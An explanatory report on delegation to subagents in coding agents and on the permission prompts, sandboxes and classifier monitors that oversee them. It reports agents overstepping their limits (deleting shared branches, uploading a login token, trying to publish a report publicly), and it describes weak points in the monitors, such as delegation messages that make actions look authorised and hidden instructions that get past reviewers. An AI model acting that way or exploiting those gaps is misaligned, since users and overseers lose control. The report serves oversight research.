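Ding and colleagues then compared every pair of runs and found 625 in which the run with subagents available did better and 703 in which it did worse. In 305 of the 625 better runs, the lead agent never used a subagent, so delegation can't explain the improvement. The different instructions may have helped in some of these, and others may be luck. When delegation did help, it was usually because subagents kept bulky material out of the lead agent's context or worked in parallel. When the lead agent succeeded alone but failed with subagents, the most common cause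 was a subagent error that carried through to the final result.

All the models ran in software adapted from Kimi Code, which is made by Kimi K3's developer. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 might do better in Codex and Claude Code, the products their makers prepare them for. The lead agent's prompt also included examples of delegation, which may have encouraged GPT-5.6 Sol to use subagents so often. Its successor used none in *Singularity-Bench*, which suggests that the instructions matter at least as much as the model's own judgement.

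### How capable the lead agent has to be

Some models may not be able to manage subagents reliably. In *The Harness Effect*, Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026) scored six models on tasks that required delegation. Palmyra X6 completed 86% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 85%, Gemini 3.1 70%, GLM 5.1 58%, Gemini Flash 3.5 45% and Qwen 3.6 42%. Ali and colleagues conclude that delegation requires a minimum level of ability, and that offering it to weaker models mostly produces failures.

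The researchers work for Writer, which makes both Palmyra X6 and the software that ran the agents, so the company has a commercial interest in the result. The test had only 22 tasks covering nine abilities, including delegation, so each score must be based on very few tasks. The older software in the comparison had no subagents, so these scores can't show whether the models would have done better alone.

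The idea of a minimum level of model capability is still plausible. Writer's newer software made results worse on other abilities only for the three smaller models, and mostly on work with many tools or steps. The idea also fits Cognition's experience with SWE-1.5, which was too weak to know when to consult a better model.

A developer with a limited budget has to decide whether to spend it on a more capable lead agent or more capable subagents. In January 2026, Żywot, Chen and colleagues tested this choice with Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* A lead agent with 8 billion parameters (a rough measure of model size) directed three subagents, which searched the web, ran code and read files.

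When the lead agent could reason in writing before acting, the size of its subagents hardly affected its GAIA score. It scored 23.0% with subagents of 1.7 billion parameters, 23.0% with 8 billion and 23.6% with 32 billion. The 0.6-point difference is one question out of 165. Without this reasoning, it scored 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3% with the same three sizes. Letting only the 8-billion-parameter subagents reason raised the score from 12.7% to 15.8%, a much smaller gain than letting only the lead agent reason.

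This supports spending on the lead agent, but only for simple subtasks. Each subagent handled a request in a single turn, so it was more like a tool with a language model inside than one of Claude Code's subagents, which may work through dozens of files. The models are also small and old, and even the best failed most GAIA questions.

The study offers weaker evidence for delegation itself than its title suggests. The small team matched a single 32-billion-parameter agent on GAIA, but a single 8-billion-parameter agent with the same tools and reasoning was only 1.2 points behind the team. The gap was much larger on AIME, a set of competition maths problems, where the team solved 55% and the small single agent solved 40%. But the lead agent stopped calling its subagents on those problems once reasoning was on. The team also had a structured record of its earlier steps, which the single agent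 lacked, and without that record the team solved only 36.7%. The record, rather than the subagents, therefore probably explains the team's advantage in maths.

### Task, model or budget

*SwarmBench* and *Singularity-Bench* reach opposite results on whether one agent with a team's budget can match the team. Haiku 4.5 with the extra money still lost to its team on three tasks, while Opus 5.5 working alone at medium effort beat its team for less money. The most likely explanation is the type of task. Agents can read twenty-four documents separately, but the best way to write a GPU routine depends on the design of the whole server. Haiku also spent its money repeatedly revising an answer, whereas Opus could measure whether each change made the server faster. Because the models differ too, the two studies can't show how much each difference matters.

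All eight models in *MS-Eval* did the same work under the same limits, so task type can't explain why their results disagree. The difference must come from the models or from how well the test software suited them. The same applies to the opposite results for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, although those two models also ran in different products, and a second run of each might narrow the gap.

*The Harness Effect* and *MS-Eval* tested different things about Claude. Sonnet 4.6 completed 85% of its delegation tasks, while the newer Sonnet 5 did worse with subagents than without them. These results are compatible because a model can be good at managing subagents and still do better by itself.

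Żywot and colleagues found that the choice of subagent model hardly mattered, while Gao and colleagues found that it did. When Gao and colleagues gave lead agents notes from earlier runs, the most useful notes described what each subagent model was good at, and removing them lowered scores by an average of 2.5 points. Here too, the task probably explains the different findings, since a small model can run a web search but may struggle to draft part of a survey article.

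Those survey articles are also a partial test of Yan's objection, because the lead agent has to combine drafts from subagents that worked separately. The team beat a single agent with the same budget by more than 9 points, so conflicting decisions didn't cancel out the benefit. But a reader can tolerate two sections in slightly different styles, whereas a program may fail if two parts are written with different assumptions about what a function returns.

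## Permissions, approval and the power to stop a run, 2025 to 2026

The user of a coding product can still approve or refuse actions, change permissions and stop the run while subagents are working. This is harder than with a single agent because the user normally reads only the lead agent's conversation. Claude Code and Codex therefore have rules for passing a subagent's approval requests to the user. Since spring 2026, both have also had an option to send most of those requests to a second model instead.

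### A subagent's request in Claude Code

Suppose a subagent is testing the checkout page in the background for the programmer at the online bookshop and tries to run a command that would reset the test database. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. According to Anthropic, the permission prompt appears in the main session and names the subagent. If the programmer approves, the subagent continues. Pressing Escape denies the command but doesn't stop the subagent, which can try to finish the test another way.

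The programmer can also give a lasting answer, such as allowing the command for the rest of the session. That answer applies to every agent in the session, including the lead agent, even if the programmer was thinking only about the tester.

Most subagents can't ask the user questions. If a testing subagent is unsure whether anyone needs the old test data, it can only request approval for the reset, and the programmer has to notice the risk from the command.

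### Which permission mode applies

A subagent's file can specify a permission mode, but the main session's mode often overrides it.

| Main session's mode | Mode the subagent gets |
| --- | --- |
| Manual: asks before most actions | Usually the one in its file, or Manual if the file has none |
| Accept edits: allows file changes in the project | Accept edits |
| Auto: a model reviews actions | Auto |
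| Bypass: turns off nearly all prompts | Bypass |
| Plan: research only, until the user approves a plan | Plan |

A subagent's file therefore can't impose a stricter mode on it when the session runs in auto mode. If the programmer sets a payments subagent to Manual mode but starts the session in auto mode, the subagent won't ask before each action. The programmer can restrict it more reliably by removing tools from its list or adding a deny rule, which blocks an action in every mode.

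In a Manual session, a subagent's file can loosen the rules, for example by letting a formatting subagent edit files without asking, but it can't turn off all prompts. Claude Code ignores the permission mode set by any subagent that comes with a plugin, so someone else's subagent can't loosen the user's rules through that setting.

### Agents can't approve for the user

A subagent treats messages from the lead agent as ordinary instructions, but Anthropic states that no agent's message counts as the user's approval or changes a subagent's permission settings. If the lead agent tells the tester that the programmer approves of the reset, the permission prompt stays open until the programmer answers it.

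Reports from subagents to the lead agent carry the label mentioned earlier, which marks them as lacking the user's authority even if they include a claim of approval. Claude Code also marks notifications from background subagents as automated events. The lead agent receives everything as text in one context window, so without these labels "approved: publish the new checkout page" could look like an instruction from the programmer.

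The label is a prompted limit, so the lead agent could still believe a false claim of approval. The session's permission checks are the enforced limit, and any action the agent then attempts must pass them. In Manual mode, the programmer would see a prompt before the page went live. In bypass mode, the programmer would probably see no prompt, and the label would be the main protection.

### Codex's sandbox

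Codex relies more on a sandbox, a set of enforced limits on which files an agent can change and whether it can use the network. By default, an agent can work freely within these limits but must ask to go beyond them.

Subagents inherit these limits. When a subagent needs approval, the prompt appears even if the user is looking at the main conversation, and it shows which thread the request came from. OpenAI explains that the user can open that thread before deciding, which helps when the reason for the request is in the subagent's conversation.

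If nobody can answer, as in an automated overnight run, the action fails and the lead agent receives an error. Claude Code's non-interactive runs work similarly. They start in Manual mode unless the developer chooses another, and they deny any action that needs approval unless the developer has already arranged it (Anthropic). This is safe but can leave work unfinished, since a tester that needs to download a package has to continue without it. A run in OpenAI's Agents SDK can instead pause until an employee returns to approve the download.

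A user can mark a Codex subagent as read-only in its file. But when Codex starts a subagent, it reapplies any permission choices the user has made during the session, even if the file sets different defaults. A user who has loosened the session's permissions should therefore check that a subagent marked read-only is still read-only.

### How users supervised Claude Code

Permission prompts protect users only if they read them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

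Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. The study divided Claude's work into stretches, each lasting from when Claude started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of these stretches, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

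That is plausible, but the results could have other explanations. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use a coding agent that much may have been more willing to trust it from the start. The default settings then required approval, so some users may have taken time to find the other options. Anthropic also reports the two trends separately, so the people who approved everything automatically weren't necessarily the ones who interrupted.

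The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic found that the most common reason for interruptions was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it did so more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic considers these pauses an important form of oversight, but auto mode now encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions.

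### From manual approval to auto mode

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they were willing to disagree about how to approach a task. Magentic-UI also asks users to approve a plan before work starts.

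Most permission prompts are probably for safe actions, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

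The testers had little to lose in a test environment, so programmers might be more careful with their own code. But the decline over a session is still a concern for work with subagents, because several agents can produce prompts faster than one.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

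Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team subscriptions on 14 August 2026. By November, it was the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. In late October, Anthropic began making it the default in most of its other Claude apps.

### How auto mode checks a subagent

In auto mode, a separate model, called a classifier, reviews proposed actions in place of the user. Reading files and editing most files within the project need no review, but most other commands and network requests do. The review is meant to prevent harm such as deleting data or sending it to outsiders. A bad edit to the checkout code would normally pass, so the programmer or the tests would have to catch it.

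The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that the explanations could lead the classifier to classify a dangerous action as safe, and that the results can include hostile instructions from web pages and files. Without them, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If an agent cancels a job the user never named, for example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a list or invented it.

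Delegation creates a further problem because the lead agent's message to a subagent looks like a message from the user to the classifier monitoring that subagent. If the user asks for a faster checkout page and the lead agent tells a subagent to delete old orders, the deletion would seem to be what the user wanted.

Claude Code runs the classifier before the subagent starts, when the classifier can still compare the task with the programmer's request. Claude Code can then refuse to start the subagent. While the subagent works, its actions go through the same checks as the lead agent's. The classifier also reviews messages between agents before delivery, including new instructions to a running subagent.

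When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and its report, in case something the subagent read misled it. If the classifier finds a problem, the lead agent still gets the report, with a security warning at the top. The warning protects the lead agent from misleading text, but it can't undo anything the subagent has already done.

### Published error rates

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and is meant to block too much. If it flags an action, the model considers the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

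| Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed, from 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data missed, from 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is meant to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets more of these actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up code changes as permission to overwrite their history.

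The 17% is uncertain because it represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since changed the model and given the classifier more information. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, the share of deliberately difficult attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%, but these attacks were synthetic, so the result doesn't replace the 17%.

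None of these figures is specific to subagents. Two checks that each miss 17% of overeager actions would probably together miss more than the roughly 3% expected if their errors were independent. If the classifier wrongly approves the delegation message, the subagent's later actions will look authorised, which makes a second miss more likely.

False alarms also matter because Claude Code goes back to prompting the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, 84 subagents making 60 tool calls each would trigger about 20 false blocks. If those all counted towards the session's total, the prompts could return even though no agent had done anything wrong.

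In March, a non-interactive run ended when it reached either threshold. By November, Anthropic said such a run would continue without the blocked action. The agent may find a safer way to finish, but it can also keep using tokens on a task it isn't allowed to complete.

### When agents exceed their instructions

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases where agents took more initiative than the user wanted. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of development) from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database.

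In one case, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When that failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode's classifier blocked the second attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do.

Anthropic doesn't identify any of these agents as subagents, so the cases show overeager behaviour without showing that delegation caused it. Magentic-One is a closer example, since its agents were working under an Orchestrator when they tried to email a textbook's authors for help. But the task or the model, rather than the division of work, could have caused that behaviour too.

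### Automatic review in Codex

OpenAI introduced a similar feature, Auto-review, in April 2026. It reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, and users have to select it, because OpenAI sends approval prompts to the user by default.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions from OpenAI's internal use. Agents carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. With manual approval, users would have been prompted about the other 720. Instead, an automatic reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

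The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, a miss rate of 9.7%. Anthropic's 17% miss rate isn't directly comparable because it comes from real actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people and automated tests found ways to mislead the reviewer, and that harmful actions inside the sandbox don't reach it.

Codex's reviewer gets more information than Claude Code's classifier. According to OpenAI, it typically receives the user's messages, tool results and the agent's visible updates, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The extra information could help it establish where a job's name came from, but also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written. When Anthropic gave its classifier the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions.

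In one test, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran the same attacks against both companies' products. Hidden instructions succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% with full access. They never succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode, so the test is better evidence about the models than about which company has the better reviewer. OpenAI had also updated Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

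After a denial, Codex tells the agent to continue only if it has a much safer alternative, and otherwise to ask the user. Codex interrupts the work after three denials in a row or ten within a recent window (OpenAI's *Auto-review*).

### Stopping and resuming a subagent

In Claude Code, both the user and the lead agent can stop a subagent without ending the whole run. The lead agent can send a message to restart a subagent that it stopped, but Claude Code rejects its messages to a subagent that the user stopped.

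The lead agent can resume a subagent that it stopped itself, but it can't resume one that the user stopped until the user restarts it. To restart it, the user types into the subagent's transcript while it is still listed in the panel, where it stays for 30 seconds after being stopped. Stopping a subagent doesn't cancel its task, so a user who wants the work abandoned should also tell the lead agent.

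The user can redirect a subagent with a message instead of stopping it. Claude Code can deliver the message while the subagent is waiting for a command to finish, but if the model is writing a response, it can't do so until the response is finished.

In Codex, users can ask the lead agent to redirect or stop a subagent, but this works only if the lead agent interprets the request correctly and carries it out. Users can also stop subagents directly from a panel in the code editor. According to OpenAI, the web version of ChatGPT Work shows subagents' activity in a sidebar, but the sidebar has no controls for stopping or redirecting an individual subagent.

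In OpenAI's hosted Multi-agent feature, the `interrupt_agent` action is meant for agents to use, and OpenAI tells developers that their applications shouldn't execute it. If the bookshop's security reviewer starts repeating useless searches, the application can therefore leave the problem to the other agents or take a less targeted step, such as closing the connection.

### What users and developers can inspect

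Users need some idea of what a subagent is doing to intervene sensibly. Claude Code saves each subagent's transcript separately and keeps it for 30 days by default. Compacting the main conversation doesn't affect these transcripts. If the lead agent's summary omits a failed test, the programmer can find it in the testing subagent's transcript. Codex users can also open a subagent's thread, though few people will read every thread when there are dozens of subagents.

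Developers using Multi-agent see less because the messages between agents are encrypted, including the task that a new subagent receives. Developers can see which agent sent each message and which received it, but not its contents. Multi-agent also doesn't support reasoning summaries, the short accounts of a model's reasoning that developers can otherwise request.

Some of the work remains visible. The developer's application can log calls to its own functions, and OpenAI's sample programs print text that subagents write as they work, labelled with each agent's name.

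Being unable to read the encrypted delegation messages is a more serious loss, because many failures begin there. When Anthropic's early research subagents duplicated each other's work on semiconductors, its engineers could trace the problem to vague instructions. If two reviewers covered the same code, a developer using Multi-agent could see the duplication but not the instructions behind it. The developer could ask the root agent what it told each reviewer, but could not check its answer against the original messages.
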